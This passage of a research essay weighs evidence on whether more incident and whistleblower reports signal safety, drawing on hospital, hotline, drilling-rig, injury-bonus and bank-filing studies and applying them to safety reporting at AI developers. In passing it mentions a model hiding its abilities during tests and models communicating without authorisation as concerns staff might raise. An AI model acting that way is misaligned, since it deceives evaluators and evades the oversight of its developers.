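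The same difficulty affects a programme at Oregon Health & Science University, which offered residents a retirement benefit worth 1.5% of salary alongside an education campaign. Residents' reports rose 5.6-fold, according to AHRQ PSNet's *A novel approach to increase residents' involvement in reporting adverse events*, a summary on a US government patient-safety website. Reporting also rose at another hospital that paid surgeons to report their own incidents, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Show me the money, I'll show you my complications* (2022).

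*Increasing Patient Safety Event Reporting Among Pediatric Residents* (Vijayan and Limon, 2022) gives a better idea of how much the money adds, because the hospital introduced its measures one at a time. Paediatric residents filed an average of 0.6 reports a month at the start and 12.3 by the stage at which they received direct feedback on their reports. The average rose to 16.6 when the hospital encouraged residents to develop solutions to the problems they had reported and offered a financial incentive for doing so. The differences between the steps were not statistically significant. On these figures, most of the increase came before anyone was eligible for money, though the later steps may have benefited from the earlier ones.

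Several hospitals greatly increased reporting without paying anyone. In the study with the strongest design, *Effects on incident reporting after educating residents in patient safety* (2011), Jansma, Wagner and colleagues gave residents at one Dutch hospital a patient safety course and used residents at a comparable hospital as a control group. Reports rose from 19 to 44 after the course and stayed higher for a further eight months, while the control hospital showed no change. The comparison makes it less likely that a wider trend caused the rise, although the two hospitals could have differed in many ways besides the course.

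Other unpaid programmes relied on before-and-after figures, like those at Duke and Oregon. In *Improving Incident Reporting Among Physician Trainees*, 73 residents got laminated instructions and weekly safety rounds, and the median rose from one report a month to ten. *A Quality Improvement Initiative to Improve Patient Safety Event Reporting by Residents* describes a rise from 15 to 29 reports a month, which the hospital broadly maintained for nine months. Because a few enthusiasts could have produced the whole increase, this team also counted how many different residents filed reports, and that number rose too. An AI developer could easily make the same check, at least for named reports.

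AHRQ PSNet summarises an education programme that encouraged residents to report errors but gave them no formal feedback. It had modest success in the short term, but the vast majority of residents still reported nothing. The researchers thought the lack of feedback was the likely reason. Hospitals can also require reports. *Improving Resident Physician Participation in Reporting Patient Safety and Quality Concerns* (Craig, Smith and Shaeffer, 2024) describes a programme that made every first-year resident file at least one report and promised feedback on each. This requirement raises the count whether or not residents become more willing to speak up.

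The main gap in this evidence is the quality of the extra reports. The number of reports at Duke doesn't show how many described a serious problem or led the hospital to change anything. There is some evidence on quality from Oregon. Becker's Hospital Review's *Financial Incentives and Education May Increase Adverse Outcomes Reporting Among Residents* gives the number of residents as 680 and states that near misses, in which something goes wrong but harms nobody, rose from 6% to 27% of residents' reports. This could be good news, since a near miss lets a hospital fix a fault before it hurts a patient. But without reading the reports, we can't rule out that residents looked for easy ones to file.

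Another programme tried to improve the quality of reports, which a reward for volume does not address. *Use of a Rubric to Improve the Quality of Internal Medicine Resident Event Reporting* describes training residents in what a useful event report contains. Their median score for identifying the key elements rose from 4 to 8. This score measures what residents knew straight after the training, not what they wrote on a busy ward months later.

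### Complaints that nobody can trace

Random inspections protect a reporter because an investigation no longer proves that anyone complained. *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) applied the same principle to survey answers, in a phone survey of 2,245 workers at two plants of a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer. Interviewers asked workers whether their line supervisor had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed them in the past year.

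Some workers answered these questions in the ordinary way. For the others, the system recorded two in every ten answers, picked in advance, as "yes" whatever the worker said. It never changed a "yes" to a "no". The interviewer explained this before asking the questions. So even if a supervisor saw a worker's recorded "yes", it would not prove that the worker had complained.

Because the researchers know how many answers the system fixes, they can remove its effect from the total:

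share who said yes = (recorded share − 0.2) / 0.8

Suppose 60 out of 1,000 workers want to say yes. The system records "yes" for 200 workers regardless of their answers. Among the other 800, 48 say yes on average, so the survey records 248 yeses, or 24.8%. Subtracting 0.2 from 0.248 leaves 0.048, and dividing by 0.8 gives 0.06, the 6% who wanted to say yes. The researchers recover the right total, but only 60 of the 248 recorded yeses belong to workers who wanted to say yes. A supervisor who assumed that a worker with a recorded yes had complained would be wrong about three times in four.

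Far more workers reported harassment under this system. The table gives the corrected figures across all versions of the survey.

| | Asked directly | With random yeses |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | 8.7% | 13.5% |
| Physical harassment | 1.9% | 5.7% |
| Sexual harassment | 2.8% | 7.7% |

Compared with the plainest version of direct questioning, the random yeses raised reports of threats by 45%, of physical harassment by 290% and of sexual harassment by 271%. The researchers also tried having interviewers chat about family and hobbies first, and leaving out questions that identified the worker's team and supervisor. Neither had a clear effect by itself. The result for leaving out identifying questions suggests that companies may not win trust just by removing names from a form.

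The workers had less than seven years of schooling on average, so confusion was a concern. About 9% of those in the random-yes group got at least one of two check questions wrong. When Boudreau and colleagues counted all of these workers as having said no, reporting was still 3.6 to 3.8 percentage points higher than under direct questioning. The groups did not differ in their answers to a later sensitive question that interviewers asked everyone directly. This suggests that workers were responding to the random yeses and had not just become more trusting. But the explanation also told them that the system was "safe", and the researchers accept that this reassurance may explain part of the increase. They propose repeating the experiment with the same words but only one fixed "yes" in every 100 answers.

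They also assume that nobody made a false complaint. This is reasonable because victims of harassment in that setting face stigma, and the survey led to no action against individual supervisors. They looked for signs that ambition motivated complaints from workers with enough schooling to become supervisors, who might gain from damaging one, and found no consistent pattern. False complaints would be a bigger worry if recorded "yes" answers affected a supervisor's promotion.

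The survey also gives a rare estimate of how much harassment a company's own channels miss. Boudreau and colleagues asked workers who reported harassment under direct questioning whether they had also used one of the factory's channels. From the answers, they calculated that the company would have heard about physical harassment from 0.98% of workers. When the survey added random yeses, 5.7% reported it. The channels picked up about one case in six, and about one in four for sexual harassment. These figures are rough because they compare different groups of workers. If some victims stayed silent even with the random yeses, the channels missed more.

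In 40% of teams, at least one worker reported sexual harassment. Only 8% of those teams had a second worker who reported it. Boudreau and colleagues conclude that companies will miss most cases if they wait for several complaints before acting. The problem may be a little less extreme than these figures suggest, because teams averaged 53 workers and only about seven per team gave usable answers. A second victim could easily have been among the rest.

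An older method with the same purpose asks people to roll a die in private and say "yes" if it lands on certain numbers. It depends on people following the instruction, and many innocent or frightened people refuse to say "yes" when they roll one of those numbers. This undermines the protection for people who report and makes the estimates wrong. When the survey system changes the answers itself, nobody can opt out, but respondents have to trust whoever runs it. Boudreau's team used a respected university institute to collect the answers.

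Random yeses also make results from small groups less precise. Suppose three people in a 50-person safety team, or 6%, want to say yes to a survey question. If the system sets each answer to yes independently with a 20% chance, the corrected result will typically be off by about 7 percentage points, more than the 6% being measured. If the system instead sets exactly ten of the 50 answers to yes, the typical error falls to less than 2 points. Boudreau and colleagues used a version of this second method. It gives somewhat weaker protection if the data leak, because someone who knows how many yeses the system set can tell whether there were any real ones.

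### From the experiments to AI engineers

The rewards in these studies were large compared with what people risked. Butler's $5 was twice the cost of reporting, and a trainee doctor who reports a routine incident probably risks little. The engineer with the hidden-abilities concern faced an expected loss of $40,000 plus $1,000 of effort, so a reward at Butler's ratio would be $82,000. A $200 credit would be much closer to the Duke bonus and could well have the same kind of effect, producing many more reports of ordinary faults.

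A bigger difference is how certain people are about what happened. Employees in both laboratory experiments knew whether somebody had broken a rule, and garment workers knew whether a supervisor had hit them. An engineer may have a strange test result and three possible explanations. The useful response is often to help the engineer find out which explanation is right. The hospital studies suggest that people file more reports when they hear what happened to their last one. This seems likely to hold for engineers, who would also learn which of their doubts were worth pursuing.

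Protecting AI staff who report would probably lead to fewer false reports than the Hamburg experiment did. Reporting there was free and guaranteed that the employee kept the job. Mechtenberg and colleagues expect fewer unfounded claims in real workplaces, where a false claim can damage someone's prospects. OpenAI's ban on retaliation still allows ordinary performance management, so reporting doesn't guarantee a job. Highly paid engineers can also usually find other work, so they have less reason to protect their jobs with false reports.

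The prosecutors' payoffs justified some of their caution, but they also held back when reports were reliable enough to act on. An AI developer's break-even share would probably be far lower, but a compliance officer who suspects that staff report to protect themselves, or to collect a bonus, might still hold back in the same way. A company that strengthens protection should therefore check whether the share of reports that get a full review falls afterwards.

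The random-yes method would work best at an AI developer as a survey run alongside the reporting channel. The company could ask all its staff, "In the past three months, have you kept a serious safety concern to yourself?" and have an outside body record a fifth of the answers, chosen at random, as "yes" whatever the person said. After correcting for those answers, the company could estimate how many people were holding back, which it can't learn from the number of reports. Engineers would easily understand the arithmetic, but they might ask for proof that the outside body had discarded the original answers.

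The method can't replace the reporting channel. A recorded "yes" contains no logs or explanation, and the company couldn't ask the person for details without undoing the protection. It also couldn't halt a launch because of one "yes" that might well have come from the system rather than the person. Boudreau and colleagues suggest mild responses to such weak evidence, such as reviewing a manager more thoroughly. At an AI developer, a high share of yeses in one department could prompt an outside reviewer to interview everyone there, so that being interviewed wouldn't identify anyone as having actually answered "yes".

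## Records from companies and hospitals that compare report numbers with outcomes

The experiments show what makes people report, but not whether organisations that receive more reports later have less trouble. Records covering hundreds of organisations can show whether the two are correlated, but not easily why, because nobody randomly assigned these organisations to receive many reports or few.

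### Companies with busy hotlines

The best evidence that a high count is a good sign comes from US companies. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires listed companies to have an internal reporting system. Stubben and Welch analysed nearly two million reports from more than 1,000 of these companies in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020). NAVEX, the hotline vendor whose system Anthropic uses, supplied the data. The researchers couldn't read what people had written, but they could see what type of problem each report concerned, how much information it contained, how often managers opened it and how the review ended.

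The researchers wanted to know whether a high number of reports mainly means that a company has many problems or that its managers hear about problems in time to fix them. Companies with more reports should later face more fines and lawsuits in the first case and fewer in the second.

In a 2018 article based on 1.2 million internal reports, *Whistleblowers Are a Sign of Healthy Companies*, Stubben and Welch found that companies that used their reporting systems more actively faced fewer lawsuits. They measured activity by the number of reports, the amount of information in each, and how often managers reviewed them. They compared companies one standard deviation apart on this measure. In a bell-shaped distribution, that is the gap between an average company and one that is more active than about 84% of the others.

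| Company with the more active system | Next year | Over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Pending material lawsuits | 3.9% fewer | 6.9% fewer |
| Total legal settlements | 8.9% lower | 20.4% lower |

Only large cases count as material. In an interview for JD Supra's *Report on Whistleblower Reporting*, Welch put the threshold at 5% of a company's gross margin.

A 2019 version of the study looked at the number of reports alone. According to Fulcrum Inquiry's *Value of Whistleblower Reporting* (2019), 10% more reports per employee went with 3.1% less in government fines and 1.2% less in settlements. If the same proportions held for bigger differences, a company with twice as many reports per employee would pay about 20% less in fines and 8% less in settlements. The advantage is modest, but a nervous director might expect more reports to go with higher fines and settlements.

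Every large company has problems. If companies differ less in how many problems they have than in how many they hear about, a high count mostly means that a company hears about more of its problems. This is the optimistic reading of these results, and other findings fit it. Companies with weak corporate governance, or with signs that they manipulate their earnings, used their hotlines less. Companies with busy hotlines also had no more staff reporting to regulators, though one might expect more if these companies behaved unusually badly. The AI Whistleblower Initiative relies on this evidence when it argues that more reports can be healthy.

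### Good hotlines or good managers

Stubben and Welch looked at lawsuits in the years after the reports, which makes it less likely that lawsuits caused the difference in reporting. But executives can often predict a lawsuit. According to the 2020 paper, managers may regard a hotline as a liability because its records could be used in court. A company that expects to be sued has a reason to discourage written reports, and its count would fall before the lawsuit was filed. Some pending lawsuits may also have begun before the reports were made, since big cases can last for years.

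Stubben and Welch acknowledge a similar ambiguity about earnings in *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post about their findings. Companies that manipulate their earnings might choose not to promote a hotline, or a well-used hotline might prevent the manipulation.

Good management is an even simpler explanation, because it could produce both more reports and fewer lawsuits. Suppose a well-run company has 100 problems and its staff report 40% of them, while a badly run company of the same size has 200 problems and its staff report 10%. Suppose also that one problem in 50 leads to a lawsuit, whether or not anyone reports it.

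| | Well run | Badly run |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 100 | 200 |
| Reports | 40 | 20 |
| Lawsuits | 2 | 4 |

Good management may lead to both more reports and fewer lawsuits. A well-run company could then have twice as many reports and half as many lawsuits as a badly run one, even if no report prevented a lawsuit. Pelletier (2019), in *Whistleblower Hotlines*, quotes Stubben and Welch's finding that companies with weaker internal controls use their hotlines less, as this explanation predicts.

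The researchers adjusted for several differences between companies, including governance. But their governance index covers arrangements such as golden parachutes for executives and staggered board elections. It doesn't measure how managers respond when somebody mentions the hotline. Welch told JD Supra that he didn't believe the number of reports could be separated from how seriously management engages with them. If he is right, a company can't expect the same benefits from raising the number alone.

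It would help if NAVEX ran a randomised trial, offering a free campaign to promote the hotline to a random half of its clients and comparing fines and lawsuits in both halves over the next three years. NAVEX may have little incentive to do so, because it sells hotlines and the existing results already suit it. It has republished two of the researchers' articles on its website. The study appeared in a respected accounting journal, and there is no reason to think that NAVEX influenced the analysis. But the data are proprietary, so others would find them hard to check, and they exclude companies that chose another vendor.

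### Mostly complaints about colleagues

Even if hotlines do prevent lawsuits, most of the reports in this study have little to do with the safety of a product. Stubben and Welch give the following breakdown:

| Subject | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| Personnel matters, such as discrimination and harassment | 54.9% |
| Business integrity, such as bribery and false records | 15.7% |
| Misuse of company assets | 11.8% |
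| Workplace safety | 8.1% |
| Accounting and finance | 0.7% |
| Unclassified | 8.7% |

With this mix, a hotline that received 14 reports would have about eight on personnel matters and one on workplace safety. The table has no obvious category for a report that a model hides its abilities during tests.

An early report of harassment could prevent a lawsuit, because the company can act before the victim calls a lawyer. The link between reports and lawsuits is much weaker for AI safety. A model's dangerous ability might harm people outside the company years later, or do no harm until another developer copies the method, and neither would necessarily add to the original developer's legal bills. Lawsuits and fines also measure what a company pays, which can fall if its lawyers hear about a problem early and settle it quietly.

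Outside events can also change the mix of reports. The share about accounting fell after the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offered money to people who reported outside the company. The share about personnel peaked in 2017, around the time of the #MeToo movement against sexual harassment. Welch and Stubben (2020), in *Throw Out Your Assumptions About Whistleblowing*, suggest that people may have become more willing to report harassment. That would be a detection effect, which can occur even if harassment did not increase.

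AI developers also differ from the companies that use hotlines most. Stubben and Welch found that older companies used them more and fast-growing companies used them less. A young AI developer that doubles its staff in a year might have a low report count for the same reasons as other fast-growing companies, so comparing its count with an established manufacturer's would be unfair.

### When nobody wanted a high number

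Few executives in the study seem to have wanted more reports. Compliance officers told Stubben and Welch for their 2018 article that many leadership teams had a "goal" of zero reports. Other teams accepted that zero was a bad sign but worried if their numbers rose above the industry average. In a later article, Welch and Stubben describe how some managers who dislike high numbers have changed the hotline's phone number, ignored reports or retaliated against the people who make them.

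This pressure makes the correlation more believable as a description of those companies. When executives would prefer fewer reports, a high count is unlikely to be padded and suggests that staff trust the hotline anyway. Some of the low counts probably came from companies that had made their hotlines hard to use. The correlation may therefore be better evidence that suppressing reports is dangerous than that going from a healthy number to a very high one is beneficial.

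Grading companies on volume would give them a reason to raise their report counts instead of lowering them. At first this might do some good, since a company that had hidden its hotline would have a reason to post the phone number again. But the badly run company in the earlier example could also get from 20 reports to 40 by asking every department to log a few minor complaints. It would then have the same count as the well-run company and still have twice the lawsuits, so the counts wouldn't help anyone choose between the two.

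The easiest reports to add are probably also the least useful, because an employee with a quota to fill will find a minor problem sooner than a reason to suspect embezzlement. Welch and Stubben found that secondhand reports, which describe something the employee did not witness, were more likely than firsthand reports to help prevent litigation and fines. Firsthand reports were more often minor and self-serving, and they give the example "My thermostat is broken." Corporate Board Member's *When Lack Of A Red Flag Is A Red Flag* also describes secondhand reports as the ones linked to fewer lawsuits and fines.

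Reports with few details were also particularly useful. Compliance officers explained that some people write little because they want to find out who will come and talk to them, and tell the full story only in person. About 71.5% of reporters gave their names, which makes such a conversation possible. A grader who discounted short or secondhand reports as padding would lose some of the most useful ones. Welch and Stubben advise directors who see more reports to ask whether the compliance team has enough resources to investigate them. This is good advice whether the increase comes from greater trust, more problems or a reporting quota.

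### Hospitals that report more

Researchers can compare each English hospital's rate of reporting to the national system with outcomes more closely related to safety, namely its death rate and its staff's views.

*Trends in healthcare incident reporting and relationship to safety and quality data* (Hutchinson, Young and colleagues, 2009) compared 18 months of incident reports from all acute hospitals in England with other measures of safety and quality. Hospitals with higher reporting rates had better staff survey results on safety culture and better ratings for managing risk. A smaller proportion of their reports were about slips, trips and falls, which suggests that their extra reports covered a wider range of problems. But reporting rates had no apparent link with death rates adjusted for the kinds of patients treated, or with data from other safety reporting systems.

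Howell and colleagues repeated the exercise with 399,751 reports from 2011. The typical hospital filed 5.87 reports per 100 admissions. The table shows the correlation between the reporting rate and other measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, and the probability of a correlation at least that strong if there were no real link.

| Measure | Correlation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Staff say the hospital encourages reporting | 0.26 | under 1% |
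| Staff say it informs them about incidents | 0.23 | 1% |
| Staff hear about changes made after reports | 0.20 | 2% |
| Staff reported an incident in the past month | 0.18 | 3% |
| Staff say it keeps reports confidential | 0.17 | 4% |
| Staff saw an incident in the past month | 0.09 | 29% |
| Patients' ratings of their care | 0.09 | 30% |
| Deaths compared with the expected number | −0.01 | 91% |

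Reporting rates seem more closely related to whether staff feel able to report than to whether they saw anything to report, although the correlations are too weak to be sure. Even the strongest correlation is a poor basis for ranking hospitals. If you picked two hospitals at random, the one with the higher reporting rate would also score higher on encouraging reports only about 59% of the time, assuming both measures roughly follow a bell curve.

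The number of reports a hospital files doesn't indicate whether it has more deaths than expected. In Howell and colleagues' full model, a hospital with 10% more deaths than expected would file about 0.05 fewer reports per 100 admissions, with a plausible range from 0.35 fewer to 0.25 more. Differences that small are too small to tell apart from the ordinary variation between hospitals. Death rates are an imperfect measure of safety, since many deaths have nothing to do with mistakes, so this result doesn't prove that reporting fails to make patients safer.

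Both studies found that reporting rates were linked to culture but had no obvious link to deaths. According to Howell and colleagues, Hutchinson's team concluded that low reporting rates almost certainly explained the lack of a link with poor outcomes. By 2011 staff were filing far more reports and there was still no link, which weakens that explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the system may still have been recording very few incidents. Howell and colleagues cite a 2007 comparison with patients' case notes, in which the national system identified only 5% of the errors that caused harm.

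The studies had similar results, but Hutchinson and colleagues emphasise that high reporting rates go with a positive safety culture, while Howell and colleagues advise against judging a hospital's safety by its reporting rate. Both can be right, because a hospital with an open culture may still have too few doctors to keep patients safe.

Howell and colleagues' figures don't support their summary's statement that hospitals with more reports had significantly fewer negligence claims. In their full model, the coefficient for this relationship is −5.00 (p = 0.49), with a plausible range from −19.22 to 9.23. The data are consistent with fewer claims, more claims or no difference, so they don't confirm what Stubben and Welch found about lawsuits in US companies.

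Reports of actual harm gave a clearer result in the opposite direction. Hospitals had about 0.09 more harm reports per 100 admissions for each extra claim per 100 beds, and a link that strong would appear by chance 1% of the time. Howell and colleagues suggest that staff may report harm when they expect a claim. Alternatively, hospitals that harm more patients may get more claims and more harm reports.

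The total count would not show this, because 70.3% of the incidents reported over the decade caused no harm and only 0.9% caused severe harm or death. An AI developer that combined its near misses and actual harms in one count could make the same mistake. Separate counts would be more informative, at least as long as none of them was tied to a reward.

### Forty-seven filing cabinets

If high counts don't make hospitals measurably safer, the reason may be how hospitals use the reports. In *The problem with incident reporting*, Macrae (2015) summarised the problem as "we collect too much and do too little", and argued that health care had copied incident reporting from aviation without the investigations that make it work. In aviation, finding one faulty wire can lead to rapid action on every aircraft of the same type. Hospitals instead collected more reports than they could analyse, much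 like British Airways in 1989, which had 47 filing cabinets full of old investigations and too few staff to analyse them.

Macrae accepted that more reporting reflects a better safety culture, but objected to treating ever-higher numbers as the goal. Patient falls made up about a fifth of the 1.7 million reports in the national system, and most taught nobody anything new. Repeated reports of the same kind of event show that staff are willing to speak up but that the hospital isn't learning. Airline safety investigators, by contrast, worry about receiving so many reports that they miss the important ones. Macrae also warned that using the numbers to judge performance could create pressure to game them.

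His alternative was to ask for serious, specific or surprising events, keep a general category for everything else, and have an independent team investigate. Reports could be brief and even inaccurate, since the investigation would supply the details. This fits Welch and Stubben's finding about short reports. As one part of the solution, Macrae praised England's plan for a national patient safety investigator. He had an interest in the plan, which he declared, because he sat on the investigator's expert advisory group.

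Nobody can learn from an incident that goes unreported. Suppose a faulty type of pump causes five incidents a year across the country. If staff report 5% of such incidents, the national system has a 23% chance of receiving at least one report. The chance rises to 67% if they report 20%, and to 97% if they report 50%. *Experiences and Perceptions of Registered Nurses Who Work in Acute Care*, a review of research on nurses, describes under-reporting as a worldwide problem.

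In *Opportunities for incident reporting* (2015), Williams, Cooper and Carson-Stevens agreed with Macrae that simply aiming for more reports was undesirable, but argued that people could still learn useful lessons from large collections. Their group had analysed the text of more than 50,000 reports from primary care. In his *Author response* (2015), Macrae accepted that such analysis could reveal the causes of common events and help decide what to investigate. He still thought that collecting and analysing data in bulk distracted many health services from working together to improve care.

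Later writers have mostly repeated Macrae's complaint. Leistikow, Mulder and colleagues (2016), in *Learning from incidents in healthcare*, described local and national systems as overwhelmed by the volume of reports. *A Safety-II Perspective on Organisational Learning in Healthcare Organisations* contrasts more than 4 million reports in the English system with about 1.25 million in a US aviation system that started 27 years earlier, and finds little evidence that care has become safer. The gap is even wider, because Howell and colleagues counted 5.9 million reports from English acute hospitals alone by 2013. The review *How Were Patient Safety Incidents Responded to* (2025) repeats the worry that reporting has become an "industry".

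Sehgal (2024), in *What is the effectiveness of reporting systems in promoting learning in healthcare?*, lists both under-reporting and over-reporting among the limits of these systems. A hospital can easily have both problems, with thousands of reports about falls and none about a faulty pump. *The Rise of Patient Safety-II* quotes the health care reformer Donald Berwick, who wanted organisations to show both that staff use their reporting systems and that appropriate action follows. A report count shows only whether staff use the system.

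Hospitals and AI developers differ in whether their staff can tell in advance which reports will matter. Nurses have seen many falls and can recognise an ordinary one. AI engineers often can't tell whether a strange test result is a harmless bug or the first sign of a new kind of failure. The OpenAI team that observed unauthorised communication by the company's models did not escalate it as significant, and a form asking only for serious events might not have changed that. AI developers therefore have a better case than hospitals for accepting a wide range of reports, provided somebody has time to read them.

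AI developers could also use Macrae's test for learning. If a company closes a report about tests running on the wrong version of a model, and staff report the same fault three months later, the second report is good evidence that staff still speak up and that the repair didn't work.

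## Cases in which report numbers became quotas or targets

Most of the companies and hospitals in those records had little reason to inflate their counts. Other organisations have demanded reports, paid for them or rewarded staff for having none. None of these cases involves safety concerns at an AI developer, but they show how people respond when a number matters to them.

### One card a day on the Deepwater Horizon

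The Deepwater Horizon was a drilling rig that the contractor Transocean owned and the oil company BP hired to drill the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. On April 20, 2010, the well blew out, and the explosion killed 11 people.

Transocean ran an observation scheme called START, in which workers filled in cards describing safe or unsafe behaviour they had seen. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016), every Transocean employee on the rig had to file one card a day, and crew members said they got 15 minutes per shift to do it. The company treated these observations as a leading indicator, a measure meant to warn of trouble before an accident.

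About 80 of the people on board worked for Transocean. If they all followed the rule, together they spent 20 hours a day writing cards and produced about 2,400 a month. The rule would have required the same number on a perfectly safe rig.

In March 2010, the inspection firm Lloyd's Register reviewed safety on the rig for Transocean, finishing five weeks before the explosion. Workers complained in interviews that the daily rule led to unnecessary cards, which diluted real concerns, and that discussion in safety meetings was about the number of cards filed rather than their content. The New York Times, which obtained the confidential review, reported in July 2010 that many workers had entered fake data to get around the system. It said the reviewers concluded that this had distorted Transocean's view of safety on the rig. Interviews like these can establish that people invented cards, but not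 how many.

Fear, as well as the quota, may have led workers to file cards that reported nothing important. Some hesitated to write honest cards because a card could get a colleague into trouble, and one told the Chemical Safety Board that he had seen people fired over them. Writing about nothing important would have let them file something every day without harming anyone. Fear may also have been common elsewhere in the company. *Blame culture prominent on Transocean rigs*, an article in the trade magazine SHP, describes a British regulator's investigation that found a culture of "discipline, blame and zero tolerance" on four Transocean rigs in the North Sea.

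But Lloyd's Register found that almost everyone on the Deepwater Horizon felt able to raise safety concerns, and expected action if the rig's own managers could fix the problem. The crew felt they had little influence higher up in the company. So people who would readily speak to their supervisor may still have filed worthless cards, and a director who read the cards would have got a poor idea of what they were willing to say.

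Honestly completed cards probably wouldn't have prevented the explosion either. The Chemical Safety Board mainly criticizes schemes like START for drawing attention to hazards anyone can see, such as a colleague without safety glasses. A failing barrier deep in a well is much harder to spot.

In an email of September 2009, before the accident, Transocean's president, Steven Newman, complained that the company's leading indicators were "all just different incident metrics". He proposed asking each rig manager how many tasks had gone ahead without a planning discussion. Newman expected them to answer zero and wanted to follow up by asking how they knew, which they could answer seriously only by going out on deck to look.

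Other observation schemes have had similar trouble, though much of the evidence is anecdotal. According to EHS Journal's *Safety Observation Programs*, young operators at a Russian gas plant believed in their scheme until managers imposed a quota. The operators resented the quota and wrote poor observation cards, the managers complained about the data, and the plant cancelled the scheme. *Incentives are the nuclear option* (Ludwig, 2012) quotes a reader whose site suspended a monthly lunch and raffle for people who took part in observations. Participation collapsed, which suggests that many of them had been filing observations to enter the raffle.

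In *Behavior Based Safety Observations*, an anonymous forum discussion, mariners disagree about quotas. One expected crews to make things up to reach the number. Another worked on a rig with 150 to 200 people where participation had risen from 60% to 100% in a year. He admitted that an occasional card was worthless but said that good ones far outnumbered these. He added that ordering people to write cards had failed, while encouragement and support from managers had worked.

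He also credited the cards with a fall in injuries, to two minor first-aid cases in two months. This is weak evidence, because two months without a more serious injury would not be unusual. If 175 people worked 12-hour shifts for 60 days at Transocean's company-wide injury rate for 2009, they would have an average of about 0.5 injuries that needed more than first aid, and a 59% chance of having none.

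*Behavior-based safety 2022* describes a Cambridge University study of more than 1.3 million data points from 88 clients of DEKRA, a company that sells safety services. The study strongly suggests that a few dedicated observers are more effective than a process that encourages every employee to take part. An AI developer could use dedicated observers for routine checks, such as whether tests ran on the right version of a model. Relying on them to collect safety concerns would work poorly, because anyone may notice something odd.

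### Bonuses for few injuries

While Transocean demanded more cards from its crews, it paid its senior managers partly for having fewer injuries. Safety determined 20% of their bonus in 2009, and financial results determined 70%. One of the safety measures was the total recordable incident rate:

rate = recordable injuries × 200,000 / hours worked

One hundred full-time employees work about 200,000 hours a year, so the rate is roughly the number of recordable injuries per 100 workers each year. Transocean's target for 2009 was a rate below 0.82. A site with 100 workers could meet a target like that only by having no recordable injuries, since one would give a rate of about 1. If the site pays its staff a bonus for meeting the target, everyone's bonus can depend on whether one person reports a bad cut.

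The rate counts a death as one case, the same as a cut that needs stitches. The Chemical Safety Board notes that Transocean's formula produced a safety payout of 115% for 2010, the year of the explosion. A board committee reduced this to 67.4% because of the deaths, but the company still described 2010 as its "best year in safety". After a public outcry, the executives gave their safety bonuses to the families of the dead. This case shows that an injury rate can be a very poor measure of the risk of a catastrophe, but it isn't evidence that anyone hid an injury.

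The engineering contractor Shaw Group could earn safety bonuses for maintenance work at nuclear plants run by the Tennessee Valley Authority, a US government power company. According to the US Justice Department, a safety manager at Shaw left out or misdescribed more than 80 injuries between 2004 and 2006, including broken bones and torn ligaments, and the company collected over $2.5 million in bonuses. Some workers got proper medical treatment late or not at all. A court sentenced the manager to six and a half years in prison in 2013. The evidence is unusually strong because prosecutors had to prove that the records were false, but one conviction can't show how common the practice is.

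The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits government programmes for Congress, estimated in *Better OSHA Guidance Needed on Safety Incentive Programs* (2012) that 22% of American manufacturers rewarded workers for low injury rates and 14% rewarded them for particular behaviour, such as attending safety training. Many more had policies that might also discourage reports. Nearly 70% disciplined workers for unsafe acts, and 56% tested them for drugs or alcohol after an incident.

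Experts told the GAO that rewards for low injury rates could discourage people from reporting injuries. But the GAO found only two studies of this effect, and neither found a relationship. Two studies are too few to settle the question, particularly because unreported injuries are hard to count.

In 2008, Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti looked for unrecorded injuries at 38 American construction contractors by comparing the contractors' records with medical claims from an insurance scheme that covered them. Contractors with a poor safety climate had failed to record about four in five eligible injuries, and those with a good one had failed to record about half. The study did not isolate the effect of bonuses, but it shows that two companies with the same recorded injury rate can have very different actual rates.

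The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, was critical of rewards for low injury rates in 2016, when it adopted a rule against retaliation for reporting injuries. In October 2018 it issued a more permissive memorandum, which allows employers to withhold a bonus after somebody reports an injury, as long as the bonus programme doesn't discourage reporting. If the bonus is more than trivial, telling workers they are free to report may not be enough. OSHA suggests adding a reward for identifying unsafe conditions, training on the right to report, or a way to measure how willing workers are to report.

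The last suggestion is the most useful for an AI developer, because it would provide evidence about r, the share of noticed problems that staff report. The first would only add a reward for a high count to the existing reward for a low one. A worker could then earn a reward for reporting a loose handrail and lose one for reporting a fall.

### Banks that report to be safe

Injured workers can lose money by reporting, whereas American banks can be fined for not reporting. Banks must file a suspicious activity report with FinCEN, a bureau of the US Treasury, when they suspect money laundering or certain other crimes. The government sets no quota, but US law also encourages banks to file by protecting them from lawsuits by customers they report.

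| Year | Reports from banks and other deposit-taking institutions |
|---|---|
| 1997 | 81,000 |
| 2000 | 163,000 |
| 2004 | 382,000 |
| 2005 | 523,000 |
| 2007 | 649,000 |

FinCEN counted about 4.6 million reports in the 2023 financial year, though that total also includes casinos, money transfer companies and other businesses.

The 37% rise between 2004 and 2005 followed large penalties against Riggs Bank and AmSouth for reporting failures. In 2005 FinCEN's director, William Fox, warned publicly about "defensive filing", in which banks report customers to protect themselves from criticism. The crying-wolf model predicts this kind of excessive filing when fines are high.

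Banks also became better at spotting unusual transactions. For a 2009 report on these filings, the GAO asked regulators, law enforcement agencies and banks why the number had risen so much since 2000. They mainly cited automated monitoring systems, which flagged more activity, and public penalties, which led other banks to look harder at their own customers. The monitoring systems increased detection. The penalties could have increased detection, defensive filing or both, and the totals don't show which.

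The evidence on quality is also open to dispute. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, surveyed 19 of them and found that in 2017 they reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed more than 640,000 suspicious activity reports. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up on about 4% of its reports. But banks that want fewer duties have an interest in publicising a low figure, and a report can help an investigator who never contacts the bank. The GAO surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies for a 2020 report and estimated that 72% had used reports from banks and other businesses in their investigations between 2015 and 2018. That figure includes other types of report, such as those on large cash transactions, and doesn't show how many of the reports were useful.

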